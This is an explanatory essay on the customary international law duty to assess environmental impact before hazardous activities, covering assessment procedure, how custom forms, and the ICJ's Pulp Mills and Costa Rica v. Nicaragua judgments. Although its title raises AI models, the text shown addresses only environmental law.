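# The customary duty to assess environmental impact before hazardous activities, and whether it could extend to AI models

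## What is an environmental impact assessment, and how can it bind every state?

An environmental impact assessment is a study, done before a project is approved, of its likely effects on the environment and ways to avoid or reduce them. Most countries' own laws require these studies for projects such as dams, mines and motorways. International law also requires a state to assess a planned activity beforehand if the activity risks significant harm in another state. This duty is part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, so it applies even without a treaty. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, recognised the duty in 2010 in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river.

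The duty to assess environmental impact combines an administrative technique, which the United States put into law in 1969 and other countries copied, with a much older rule about what states owe their neighbours.

### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a company wants to build a tannery on a river, twenty kilometres upstream of a border. The tannery would use chromium salts and release treated wastewater into the river. National laws differ in detail, but *Assessing Environmental Impacts* (2018), a worldwide review of legislation by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), found that many countries follow the same key steps to assess a project's environmental impact.

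The process starts with screening, in which the authorities decide whether the tannery needs a full assessment. Some laws list the types of project that always need one, often above a certain size. Others leave officials to judge each case by criteria such as the sensitivity of the site, and many laws combine the two methods. A list leaves less room for ambiguity and corruption, but it doesn't take into account where the tannery would be. A size threshold also gives the company a reason to apply for two small tanneries instead of one large one, a practice known as salami slicing. German law counters this by treating closely related projects as one. When officials judge case by case, they must estimate how serious the effects will be in order to decide whether to order the study that would establish this. UN Environment regards this difficulty as inevitable.

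If the tannery needs an assessment, scoping sets the boundaries of the study. Officials and the company decide which effects matter (chromium in the water, fish, smell, wells downstream), how far down the river to look and which alternatives to compare. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) also places consultation with the affected public at this stage.

The company's consultants then record the baseline, meaning the state of the river before anyone builds. Without it, nobody could later tell what the tannery had changed. Next, they predict the plant's effects. If the plant releases wastewater at a rate *q* with a chromium concentration *c*, and the river flows at a rate *Q*, then after full mixing the added concentration is *qc*/(*Q* + *q*). Ten litres a second at 2 milligrams per litre, in a dry-season flow of 990 litres a second, adds 0.02 milligrams per litre.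 In a rainy season with ten times the flow, the same discharge adds about a tenth of that. The risk to fish is therefore greatest in the dry months, and a study that sampled the river only in the wet season would miss it. Real assessments also predict effects on sediment, food chains and human health, with far less certainty. Data are often the weak point. UN Environment found that many assessments only locate or count species in the project area, without predicting how the project would affect them.

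The study then uses these predictions to compare alternatives, such as another site, a tanning process without chromium, or not building the tannery. It also proposes mitigation, such as recycling the chromium or holding wastewater in a pond during the dry months. Good practice is first to avoid harm, then to minimise what cannot be avoided, then to restore what the project has damaged, and to offset only what remains.

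All this goes into a report, which the authorities review, usually with another round of public comment, before they decide. The International Association for Impact Assessment's *Generalised EIA Process Flowchart* shows that a project rejected at this stage can be redesigned and resubmitted. The procedure regulates how the authorities decide but leaves the decision to them. They may approve a tannery that will kill fish, provided they know about that harm and have weighed it.

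Follow-up begins once the tannery is operating. Somebody measures the river, compares the results with the predictions and, if they differ, tightens the permit conditions. UN Environment found that recent laws address this step more, but practitioners still concentrate on the stage before the decision and treat the report as an end product. It also makes several criticisms familiar in the field: the developer pays for the study and so can influence it, the study often starts after the real choice has been made, and project-by-project assessment tends to overlook the combined effect of ten tanneries on a river.

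### From an American statute to a worldwide practice

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 was the first law to require environmental impact assessments. Other countries followed, and in 1985 the European Community, now the European Union, required its members to pass such laws, according to *Environmental Review and Decision Making*.

States were slower to agree with one another. At the UN's first environmental conference, in Stockholm in 1972, governments discussed a draft principle that would have required states to supply information when their actions threatened the environment of others. They dropped it because some feared that assessment would conflict with the right to development. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required its parties to assess the effects of planned activities on the marine environment. In 1987 UNEP issued its Goals and Principles of Environmental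 Impact Assessment as non-binding guidance on how to carry out a study. In 1991 a group of mainly European states concluded the Espoo Convention, a treaty devoted to assessing environmental effects across borders, which had 45 parties by 2017.

States worldwide endorsed environmental impact assessment in 1992, in Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Principle 17 calls for an assessment, "as a national instrument", of any planned activity that will probably do significant environmental harm and needs a decision from a national authority. The declaration is not a treaty and does not bind states by itself. Principle 17 also does not mention borders. Principle 19 separately covers notifying states that may be affected by an activity and consulting them in good faith about how to prevent harm.

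UN Environment reports that in most developed countries the pressure to adopt environmental impact assessment came from civil society, whereas developing countries often adopted it because aid agencies and banks asked them to. The World Bank has required an environmental analysis of potential projects since 1984. These motives matter legally because a practice can spread across the world without any state believing that international law requires it.

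### How a practice becomes law

A rule of customary international law requires both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, their belief that the law requires the practice. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists charged with codifying and developing international law, explains how to identify these two elements in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). In one example from the commentary, states roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this does not create a legal rule because no state believes the law requires it. A belief that states do not put into practice does not create a rule either.

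Practice here means what states do through any branch of government, including statutes, court rulings, diplomatic protests and even deliberate inaction. Secret conduct does not count until other states know of it. The conduct of companies or campaigning groups counts only insofar as it prompts states to act. The practice must be widespread, representative and close to uniform, and include the states most involved in the activity. There is no minimum period, but custom cannot form instantly.

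*Opinio juris* is harder to prove. A government that studies a dam's effects because its own statute requires it is obeying domestic law, and one that does so because it has joined the Espoo Convention is complying with a treaty. On the Commission's account, neither act by itself shows a belief in a customary duty. Better evidence would be a state outside any relevant treaty that still assesses the effects on its neighbour, or a government that protests that a neighbour's failure to assess is unlawful. A treaty can also help to prove custom, because it may write down an existing rule, consolidate an emerging one, or give rise to a new practice that states later accept as law. A declaration such as Rio may show what states believed the law to be. In each case, the text has to be checked against what states actually do.

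A court is supposed to look for each element of custom separately, and it may not find them. In the *Asylum* case of 1950, the International Court of Justice examined how Latin American states had granted refuge in their embassies, and found so much contradiction and political expediency that it could not identify a rule. The United Nations commentary allows some deduction, "with caution", where a possible rule operates against the background of a more general rule that is itself custom. This matters for environmental assessment because such a general rule exists.

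Once a customary rule has formed, it binds even states that never voted for it or signed anything. The only exception is for persistent objectors, which are states that opposed the rule clearly and openly while it was forming and have kept objecting since.

### The duty not to let territory be used to harm others

The general rule behind assessment is the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, often called the no-harm rule. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* (McIntyre, 2020) traces the rule to the duty of nineteenth-century states to protect foreigners in their territory, including from crimes by private individuals.

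The duty not to cause environmental harm in other states dates from the *Trail Smelter* arbitration. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada had damaged land in the United States, and the two governments set up a tribunal. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage done between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in such a way that fumes injure another state's territory or the people and property there, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The case is a limited precedent for prevention because Canada had already accepted responsibility, so the arbitrators had little need to work out what a careful state should have done beforehand.

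The International Court of Justice stated the rule in general terms in *Corfu Channel* (1949), after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It held that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court confirmed that the environmental version of this rule is part of international law and extended it to areas that belong to no state.

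A state must exercise due diligence, the care that one can reasonably expect of it in its circumstances, but it need not guarantee that no harm will occur. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, stresses that due diligence is a standard for how carefully a state must perform some other obligation, here the obligation to prevent harm, rather than a free-standing duty. The care required depends on factors including the gravity of the possible harm, the state's capacity to act and its control over the source. She grounds the standard in the equality of states. Each has exclusive authority over its own territory and a corresponding duty to keep what happens there from injuring the others.

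Lawyers therefore call the no-harm rule an obligation of conduct rather than an obligation of result. A promise to deliver a fixed volume of water across the border each year is an obligation of result, and a state that delivers less has broken it however hard it tried. Under the no-harm rule, the state that authorises the tannery, known as the state of origin, must exercise due diligence. If it studied the risks, imposed sensible conditions and inspected the plant, it has not breached the rule even if an unforeseeable earthquake cracks a tank and the fish downstream die. If it licensed the plant without considering the river, it has fallen short of due diligence even if the water stays clean.

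Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recounts how the International Law Commission argued for years over whether the neighbour could do anything about that second case. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first jurist to lead the project, proposed that a failure to take the required steps should not by itself give a right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, would have allowed a claim only if harm followed from the failure.

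The Commission also argued about how much a state had to know to be bound by these duties. In 1989 Barbosa proposed binding a state only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, that a risky activity was under way. He later proposed presuming that it knew unless the evidence showed otherwise. Many developing countries objected because foreign companies ran hazardous plants on their territory and understood the dangers far better than the host governments did. The obvious example was the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, at a plant that the American company Union Carbide controlled. This real difficulty also shows why assessment came to matter to the no-harm rule, since a state can hardly take reasonable care against a danger it has never looked for. By 1994 the Commission's draft articles treated prior authorisation, risk assessment and notification as parts of due diligence, and the Commission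 completed its articles on prevention in 2001.

### Judgments and advisory opinions

Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, so nobody can sue the tannery's owners there. The Court can hear a dispute between states only if both consent. According to the Court's own guide, states can consent for a single dispute, through a treaty clause (over 300 treaties contain one) or by a general declaration. A state downstream of a careless neighbour may therefore have a good legal claim but no court that can hear it.

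A judgment is final, cannot be appealed, and binds only the parties to the case, so the 2010 judgment bound only Argentina and Uruguay. Other states are bound by the customary rule that the judges identified, which was already binding if they identified it correctly. Formally, then, a judgment is evidence of custom and not a source of it. According to the United Nations commentary, the weight of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the judges examined practice and *opinio juris*, and on how states and later courts receive the decision. Separate and dissenting opinions by individual judges can help explain a ruling, but they may contain points that the Court did not accept.

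An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN organ or agency instead of settling a dispute. It is not binding, except in a few cases where a treaty makes it so. As the Swiss government explains in a note on the procedure, the opinion does not directly bind states, but the international law it interprets does. On 23 July 2025, the Court gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations in respect of climate change, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The obligations it affirmed include the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts it as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly eighty years.

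## What did the Court decide in Pulp Mills?

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held for the first time that international law requires an environmental impact assessment. Argentina won on procedure because Uruguay had approved two mills without informing it as a treaty between them required. It lost on nearly everything else, as it could not prove that the one mill built had harmed the river.

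### The mills and the river treaty

The River Uruguay forms the boundary between the two countries. In 1975 they signed the Statute of the River Uruguay, which despite its name is a treaty. It created a joint commission, known as CARU, in which both governments must agree on every decision. A state that planned works that could affect the river or its water quality had to inform CARU first. CARU then had thirty days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If CARU decided that it might, or could not agree, the planning state had to notify its neighbour and supply the technical data. The neighbour had 180 days to respond, and an objection opened another 180 days for negotiation. If the talks failed, either state could go to the Court.

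The Spanish company ENCE planned the first mill near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos, opposite the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. Its local subsidiary gave Uruguay's environmental authority an impact assessment in July 2002. CARU asked Uruguay for a copy that October and again the following April, but received only a summary written for the public. Uruguay authorised the mill on 9 October 2003, but ENCE gave up the site in 2006 without building on it. The Finnish company Botnia built the second mill, called Orion, a few kilometres downstream. Uruguay authorised it on 14 February 2005 without sending CARU any documents about it beforehand, and it began operating in November 2007.

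The two mill projects represented $1.7 billion, the largest investment in Uruguay's history, according to *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010). The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, put in $175 million. People on the Argentine side expected no economic benefit and feared for farming and tourism, and protesters blockaded the bridges between the countries. Argentina went to the Court in May 2006 and asked it to suspend construction until it ruled. The judges refused because they were not convinced that building the mills would cause irreversible harm, and they said that Uruguay was building at its own risk. Payne doubts that this warning does much to protect a neighbour, since it may not be realistic to expect a state to dismantle a major project once it exists.

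### The procedural breach

The Court rejected Uruguay's arguments that it had not wrongly bypassed CARU. Uruguay argued that the companies themselves had told CARU about the mills, but the Court held that the duty to inform lay on the state and that the companies could not fulfill it. Uruguay also relied on a different procedure that the two foreign ministers had agreed on in March 2004, but it had never sent the information it promised then. Finally, Uruguay argued that a joint technical group had later taken over the negotiations, but the Court found that Argentina had not waived its rights by joining the group.

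Argentina received the assessments only after Uruguay had authorised the mills, eighteen days later for ENCE's and about six months later for Botnia's. The Court held that Argentina had to receive them before Uruguay decided whether the project was environmentally acceptable, so that Argentina could help ensure the assessment was complete. Uruguay had also authorised construction while negotiations were still going on. The Court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. Santiago Torres Bernárdez, whom Uruguay had chosen to sit in the case, cast the only vote against.

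This finding had little practical effect on Uruguay. Argentina wanted the Orion mill dismantled and sought compensation for losses in tourism and agriculture, but the Court decided that declaring the breach was sufficient satisfaction. The treaty gave neither state a veto, so once the talks had failed in February 2006, Uruguay was free to build at its own risk. It could have ended up with the same mill in the same place even if it had followed every required step.

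Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the Court's division between procedural and substantive obligations artificial. They ask whether Uruguay might have reconsidered the mill's location or technology if it had followed the procedure. Nobody can know, but the objection has some force for assessments in particular, because the Court considered them under both kinds of obligation. It treated Uruguay's delay in handing over the assessments as a procedural breach and considered their quality under the substantive duty to prevent pollution.

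### From a treaty article to a general rule

The Court had jurisdiction only over disputes about the 1975 treaty. Argentina argued that the treaty's references to international agreements incorporated other conventions on biodiversity, wetlands, endangered species and persistent pollutants, but the Court disagreed. Any duty to assess therefore had to come from the 1975 treaty, which does not mention assessments.

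The Court laid the groundwork in paragraph 101, while explaining why Uruguay had to inform CARU. It traced the customary duty of prevention to due diligence, citing *Corfu Channel*, and said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant damage to another state's environment. As Maljean-Dubois and Richard point out, the Court had been vaguer in the 1990s, when it said only that such an obligation was part of international law on the environment. Its earlier statements also had no threshold of "significant" damage. Later in the judgment, the Court added that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise private operators as well as public ones.

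Both governments accepted that Uruguay had to assess the Orion project, but they disagreed about what the assessment had to cover (para. 203). Argentina argued that it had to cover all the mill's potential impacts, and relied on the Espoo Convention and the UN Environment Programme's Goals and Principles of 1987. Uruguay replied that international law required only an assessment of harmful effects across the border, and that a state did not have to study remote or purely speculative risks.

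The Court derived the duty itself in paragraph 204, starting from Article 41 of the treaty, which requires each state to protect the river and prevent pollution by adopting appropriate rules and measures. It then recalled its 2009 ruling that the parties to a treaty may intend some of its terms to evolve with the law. The Court therefore had to read the 1975 promise to protect the river in light of what states now do to protect rivers. It said environmental impact assessment had "gained so much acceptance among States" in recent years that it could now be regarded as a requirement of general international law. The requirement applies where a proposed industrial activity risks having a significant adverse impact across a border, "in particular, on a shared resource".

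The Court adds at the end of the paragraph that a state has not exercised due diligence if it plans works liable to affect the river and does not assess their potential effects. This argument does not depend on how common assessments have become.

The phrase "general international law" usually means custom. McIntyre (2011), in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, thinks the wording leaves no room for doubt and regards this as by far the most significant part of the judgment. Maljean-Dubois and Richard also read it as recognising a customary duty, but complain that the Court did not specify whether the obligation was customary or stemmed from Article 41. The difference did not affect Uruguay, which had to do the assessment either way, but it matters a great deal for two neighbours without a river treaty, because only a customary duty would bind them.

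### What the Court left to each state

In paragraph 205 the Court declined to say what an assessment must contain. It found that neither the 1975 treaty nor general international law specified an assessment's scope and content. Neither Argentina nor Uruguay had joined the Espoo Convention. Article 41 of the treaty obliged both countries to take the non-binding Goals and Principles into account, but these asked only for detail in proportion to the effects' likely environmental significance. The Court concluded that each state determines the specific content of an assessment in its own legislation or when it authorises the project. The state must consider the project's nature and size, its likely harm to the environment and the need for due diligence in carrying out the assessment. How tightly these conditions limit a state's choice is still disputed.

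The Court was firmer about timing. A state must carry out the assessment before the project goes ahead, and once operations begin it must monitor the effects continuously, where necessary for the whole life of the project. The Court cited no authority for either requirement. McIntyre finds it curious that the Court insisted on continuous monitoring but would not endorse some better-established elements of an assessment. Under the river treaty, as the Court read it, Argentina had to receive the assessment before Uruguay decided whether the project was environmentally viable, whereas the general rule in paragraph 205 requires only that the assessment be done before the project is implemented.

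### Alternative sites and local people

Argentina first complained that the study had not compared other sites. The river at Fray Bentos sometimes flows backwards or stagnates, which keeps pollutants from dispersing, and the largest settlement on the river is close by. Uruguay answered that it had chosen the site for its large volume of water, which would dilute the effluent.

The Court first found little law requiring an assessment to consider alternatives. Under the Goals and Principles, an assessment should describe practical alternatives "as appropriate". (The Court's press release on the judgment left out those two words, which makes the requirement look firmer than it was.) On the facts, a 2006 study for the IFC showed that Botnia had evaluated four locations in 2003. It had rejected La Paloma because fresh water was limited and birds depended on the site, Paso de los Toros partly because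 the river ran too low in the dry season, and Nueva Palmira because homes and places of recreational and cultural importance were nearby. The Court was therefore not persuaded by the claim that no one had assessed alternatives.

The Court also had to decide whether Fray Bentos was a suitable site. Argentina had modelled the river using sonar measurements of its speed and direction at ten depths, taken over about a year, while Botnia's assessment had used a simpler two-dimensional model. The Court saw no need to decide which was better. It reasoned that CARU "must have taken into account" the river's capacity to absorb waste when it set its water quality standards, so a mill that had not been shown to exceed those standards did not put Uruguay in breach. This presumption was generous, since CARU had set no standard for phosphorus, the pollutant the two countries argued about most. But neither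 side had challenged the standards as inadequate, and the Court said that the two states should review them if they proved to be so.

Argentina also complained that Uruguay had not properly consulted the people the mill would affect. Both governments agreed that consultation should form part of an assessment, but the Court held that no legal obligation to consult arose "from the instruments invoked by Argentina". These were the Espoo Convention, the Goals and Principles, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention. The Court also found that Uruguay had in fact consulted people. There had been meetings in 2003 and 2004, then a public hearing in Fray Bentos in December 2004, where residents of both countries submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns. The Court also counted more than eighty interviews on both sides of the river. A non-profit organisation conducted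 these in 2005 for the IFC, the lender, after Uruguay had authorised the mill.

Payne found the legal ruling somewhat surprising, given the weight that modern treaties place on public consultation. McIntyre argues that the Commission's articles should have persuaded the Court, because their commentary says that states must inform the affected public and also find out what it thinks. *Environmental Disputes*, a chapter on the Court's environmental cases, attributes the Court's failure to clarify the role of local populations in assessments to judicial caution. However, the Court rejected only the three texts Argentina had put forward, and did not rule out a customary duty to consult. Maljean-Dubois and Richard argue that it should still have looked further, since its task is to apply international law whether or not the parties have cited the right rule.

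### How the Court judged the harm

Argentina argued that the treaty took a precautionary approach and so required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless. The Court held that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, although the other side should hand over any relevant evidence it has. It said a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

By the hearings in 2009, the mill had been running for nearly two years, so scientists could measure its effects. Argentine university scientists sampled the river at ten sites, Uruguay's environmental authority at sixteen and Botnia at four. The Court said it would mainly weigh the data, not the experts' conflicting interpretations of them. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma objected in a joint dissent to how the Court handled scientific evidence.

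The Court did not accept Argentina's allegation that dissolved oxygen had fallen to 3.8 milligrams per litre, below CARU's minimum of 5.6. Uruguay said the figure measured *oxidabilidad*, the water's demand for oxygen, so a low value was good. The Court found no evidence that the word meant dissolved oxygen, and other measurements, including Argentina's own, showed dissolved oxygen above the minimum.

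The mill's worst recorded result concerned chlorinated organic compounds, a by-product of bleaching pulp that can include long-lasting toxic substances. On 9 January 2008, two months after start-up, the wastewater contained 13 milligrams per litre. Uruguay's permit set a limit of 6, the figure Botnia's assessment had used, but allowed results to be averaged over a year. If the level had been 3 on all the other days of the year, one day at 13 would have raised the yearly average only to about 3.03. The Court said that it could not find a breach without convincing evidence of a more enduring problem. That is defensible, because one bad day at a plant does not by itself breach a duty of due diligence. It also meant that Argentina needed a long series of readings to prove its case.

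Phosphorus raised a harder problem, because the river exceeded Uruguay's standard for drinking or bathing water, 0.025 milligrams per litre, before the mill opened. Phosphorus feeds algae, and Argentina blamed the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009. Uruguay thought sewage from carnival crowds in the Argentine town of Gualeguaychú was a more likely cause. The Court was not satisfied that the mill had caused the bloom.

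The mill's total phosphorus output did not prove a breach either. About 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus reached the river each year from all sources, and the mill contributed some 15 tonnes in 2008, or roughly 0.08 per cent. Its wastewater averaged 0.59 milligrams of phosphorus per litre that year, well below Uruguay's discharge limit of 5. The Court called the mill's contribution insignificant in proportion to the phosphorus from other sources. It also took into account that Uruguay was compensating for this contribution through a 2008 agreement, under which Botnia and the state water company were to treat the sewage of the town of Fray Bentos, removing phosphorus from another source.

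Judging by proportion is weak because every polluter on a badly polluted river can make the same argument. Uruguay's environmental authority had recognised this problem in 2005, when it wrote that it was inappropriate to authorise any discharge that worsened a critical value, even if the company considered the increase insignificant. It estimated that the mill would release as much nitrogen and phosphorus as the untreated sewage of 65,000 people, and accepted the project only on condition that compensation followed. The compensation is therefore a better basis for the Court's reasoning than the 0.08 per cent figure.

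Argentina's remaining claims failed because it had not proven a link to the mill. One relied on elevated dioxins in a single fish, from a species that migrates over long distances. The Court found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, as did Raúl Vinuesa, the judge Argentina had chosen. The majority found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence or that the mill had harmed the river, but it did not find that the mill was harmless.

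### The missing state practice

The main criticism of paragraph 204 is that the Court announced a rule for all states but cited almost none of the state practice behind it. The Court named no national statute, no instance of one state assessing effects on another, and no protest by a state whose neighbour had failed to do so. The only decision it cited there was the 2009 one, which concerns how to read treaties. It did not separately consider whether states believed the practice was legally required (*opinio juris*), unless it meant the word "acceptance" to cover that. McIntyre welcomes the rule but would have liked "a more detailed examination of the practice of States", partly because the Court could then have given its view on the 1997 UN convention on shared watercourses.

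In the Court's defence, neither party disputed the point, and judges have little reason to prove what both sides accept. Uruguay agreed that international practice made an assessment of the Orion mill necessary, and itself invoked state practice to describe what the assessment had to cover. This concession is modest evidence for the rule, because Uruguay was outside the Espoo Convention and, as the defendant, had an interest in denying as much as it could. But Uruguay was also bound by the river treaty, so its concession does not clearly show that it believed it had a customary duty. Other states had no chance to contest a rule that now applies to them.

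One can also argue that the practice was obvious. Maljean-Dubois and Richard write that the Court "rightly infers" the duty from it, and by 2010 most countries had environmental assessment laws. But much of that practice consists of governments following their own statutes on domestic effects, which is weak evidence of a duty owed to neighbouring countries.

The due diligence argument is a better defence, since it follows from the care that custom already required of states and needs no survey of state practice. The International Law Commission permits this kind of deduction from an established general rule, with caution. The argument supports the result in *Pulp Mills* even if the Court gave too little evidence for its claim about practice.

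The Court did not survey state practice, so its judgment lacks the information a survey would have produced. McIntyre asks why a practice general enough to create the duty should not also inform its minimum content, and the Court did not explain this. It also left open which activities the practice covers. It used the word "industrial", which fit the pulp mill in the case, but offered no evidence that states assess only industrial projects.

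## When is an assessment required, according to the 2015 Costa Rica and Nicaragua judgment?

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* extended the duty to assess beyond industrial projects and set out how a state determines whether a project needs an assessment. It decided two disputes over the San Juan River, about Nicaragua's dredging and a road that Costa Rica was building along the bank. The Court held that the dredging needed no assessment, but that Costa Rica had broken international law by building the road without one, even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant harm.

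### The river, the dredging and the road

The San Juan River runs about 205 kilometres from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. An 1858 treaty placed part of the boundary on the river's right bank, so along that stretch the southern bank is Costa Rican but the water belongs entirely to Nicaragua. Near the coast the river splits into the Colorado River, which lies wholly within Costa Rica and takes about 90 per cent of the water, and the Lower San Juan, which carries the rest to the sea. Both countries have listed wetlands in the area under the Ramsar Convention, a 1971 treaty that protects wetlands of international importance.

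In October 2010 Nicaragua began dredging the river to make it easier to navigate. It also cut a channel through a small wetland that both countries claimed, and sent soldiers there. Costa Rica sued a month later. That December Costa Rica started work on the road, Route 1856, and Nicaragua sued a year later. The Court joined the two cases in 2013.

The Court decided that the disputed wetland belonged to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua had violated Costa Rican territory by digging there, whatever the environmental effects. The Court's environmental ruling on the dredging covers only the work Nicaragua did in its own waters.

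### The test

In *Pulp Mills* the Court had described the duty to assess as covering industrial activities. In paragraph 104 of the 2015 judgment it explained that the underlying principle "applies generally" to proposed activities that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. It again cited no state practice. Both governments broadly agreed that the duty existed, and each was accusing the other of breaching it with a project that was not a factory, so neither had much reason to argue for a narrower duty. The extension still follows from the due diligence argument in *Pulp Mills*, which applies equally to silt from a road and effluent from a mill.

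Costa Rica breached a duty that came from general international law alone, whereas Uruguay had also been bound by its river treaty with Argentina. Nicaragua relied on Article 14 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which states are to introduce procedures for assessing projects likely to harm biodiversity. The Court held that this article does not itself oblige a state to assess a project before starting it.

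Paragraphs 104 and 153 set out three steps:

1. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must ascertain whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm.
2. If there is such a risk, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the risk.

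The first step is the international counterpart of screening in national law. The state pursuing the activity must make "an objective evaluation of all the relevant circumstances", so a government's sincere belief that its project is harmless is not enough. The Court said a preliminary assessment is one way to do this but did not describe any others.

The Court did not define risk either. The *Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari* quotes the definition in the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles on prevention. That definition combines the probability of an accident with the magnitude of the injury it would cause, so a small chance of a disaster can require an assessment, as can a high chance of moderate damage.

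### Why the dredging did not need an assessment

Costa Rica feared that the dredging would draw water away from the Colorado River and harm its protected wetland. Nicaragua argued that its 2006 study of the project covered these effects and had found no significant risk. The Court observed that the study dealt with Nicaragua's own environment but also predicted no significant effect on the Colorado's flow. Experts for both countries later confirmed this prediction. The Court concluded that the programme planned in 2006 had posed no risk of significant transboundary harm to the Colorado or the wetland. Nicaragua therefore did not have to do an assessment, so it did not have to notify or consult Costa Rica under general international law.

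Nicaragua estimated that the dredging diverted less than 2 per cent of the water flowing into the Colorado River, and Costa Rica suggested no higher figure. The Colorado's flow did fall between January 2011 and October 2014, but Costa Rica admitted that there could be other causes, especially low rainfall.

The Court said much less about the wetland, and John Dugard (2015) dissented on this point in his *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*. Costa Rica had chosen him to sit in the dredging case, though he agreed with the Court that Costa Rica had broken the law over the road. He found that Nicaragua's study, its terms of reference and its attached design study never mentioned effects on Costa Rica's wetland. In 2011 an advisory mission under the Ramsar Convention had reported that changes to the river's flow would alter both countries' wetlands, and had advised Nicaragua to study the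 impact before dredging. Nicaragua replied that this report was only a draft that the Ramsar secretariat had never finalised.

Dugard mainly objected that the Court used evidence from 2015 to judge a risk that Nicaragua should have considered in 2006. Experts for both countries said that Nicaragua had since scaled the dredging down. Evidence that the smaller programme did little harm does not show that the original plan was safe. The Court's press release on the judgment, *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), says that the dredging programme "was of a limited scope", a reason missing from the judgment's paragraph on the risk.

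Dugard is right that the Court explained its finding on the wetland poorly and that it treated the road differently, but neither point establishes that the 2006 plan posed a significant risk. The most worrying evidence came from an expert Costa Rica had hired and from the disputed Ramsar report, and Dugard himself thought this risk was less obvious than the road's.

In its ruling on the dredging, the Court did not say whether Nicaragua had properly carried out the first step of the test in 2006, which was to check for a risk to Costa Rica. It examined the evidence itself and found no risk. It is therefore also unclear whether a state breaches any duty if it never checks for a risk to its neighbour and judges later find that there was no significant risk.

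### Why the road did need one

The International Court of Justice judged the road's risk as it stood at the end of 2010, when construction began. Costa Rica argued that the works were modest, since the road was clearly not a highway, partly followed existing tracks, and could only add some sediment to a river already full of it. The Court disagreed, citing the size of the project, its location and the sensitivity of the surroundings (para. 155).

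The road was to be nearly 160 kilometres long and follow the river for 108 kilometres. About half of that riverside stretch was entirely new. About half of it also lay within 100 metres of the bank, nearly 18 kilometres lay within 50 metres, and in places the road came within 5 metres. Builders would often have to cut the road into slopes, and almost a quarter of it crossed land that had been forest. Rain could therefore wash loosened soil into the river, and the Court said hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes could make the erosion worse.

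The road also passed through Costa Rica's Ramsar wetland and close to Nicaragua's. The Court held that a Ramsar listing "heightens the risk of significant damage" because it shows the environment is particularly sensitive. The main danger was that large amounts of sediment would settle in the river, harming its ecology and water quality and changing the shape of its bed.

The Court inferred the risk from facts available on a map and in a construction plan, without estimating how likely any of this harm was or how much sediment would be too much. This makes the test practical, since a state can apply it before doing detailed research, but it also makes the result hard to predict for a project with fewer warning signs, such as a shorter road further from the river.

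Bhandari worried that states would use this uncertainty to label harmful projects as harmless. He proposed that certain types of project near a border should automatically need an assessment, as they do under the Espoo Convention. The convention's list includes oil refineries, large dams, motorways and express roads. Bhandari accepted that a project missing from the list could still need an assessment. A list might not have settled this case, because Costa Rica could have argued that Route 1856 was neither a motorway nor an express road. The judges would then still have had to look at the road's size and location.

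### Costa Rica's defences

Costa Rica's counsel told the Court that the government had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build the road, and had concluded that the road posed no risk of significant harm. The Court accepted that such an assessment could have been a proper way to check for that risk, but Costa Rica produced no evidence that it had made one. A state that wants to rely on a preliminary assessment therefore needs a record of it.

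Costa Rica also argued that an emergency excused it from assessing the road's impact. Nicaragua had occupied the disputed wetland, and Costa Rica said it needed the road to reach police posts and remote communities along the river, and to evacuate people if fighting broke out. It argued first that international law itself contains an exception for emergencies. Its second argument was that international law leaves any exemption to each state's own law (a *renvoi*), and that Costa Rican law allowed one.

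The Court rejected the argument that an exemption in Costa Rican law released Costa Rica from its international duty to do an assessment. *Pulp Mills* had left the content of an assessment to each state, but not the question of whether to do one. If national exemptions applied, any government could escape the duty by passing a statute.

The Court found that no emergency had justified building the road without an assessment, so it did not decide whether international law contains an emergency exception. The road would take years to finish, and it reached only part of the area that Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate. Costa Rica had not shown an imminent threat of military confrontation in the regions the road crossed. The dispute over the wetland was already before the Court, which in March 2011 ordered both countries to keep their personnel out of the wetland. Costa Rica declared the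 emergency on 21 February 2011, after construction had begun.

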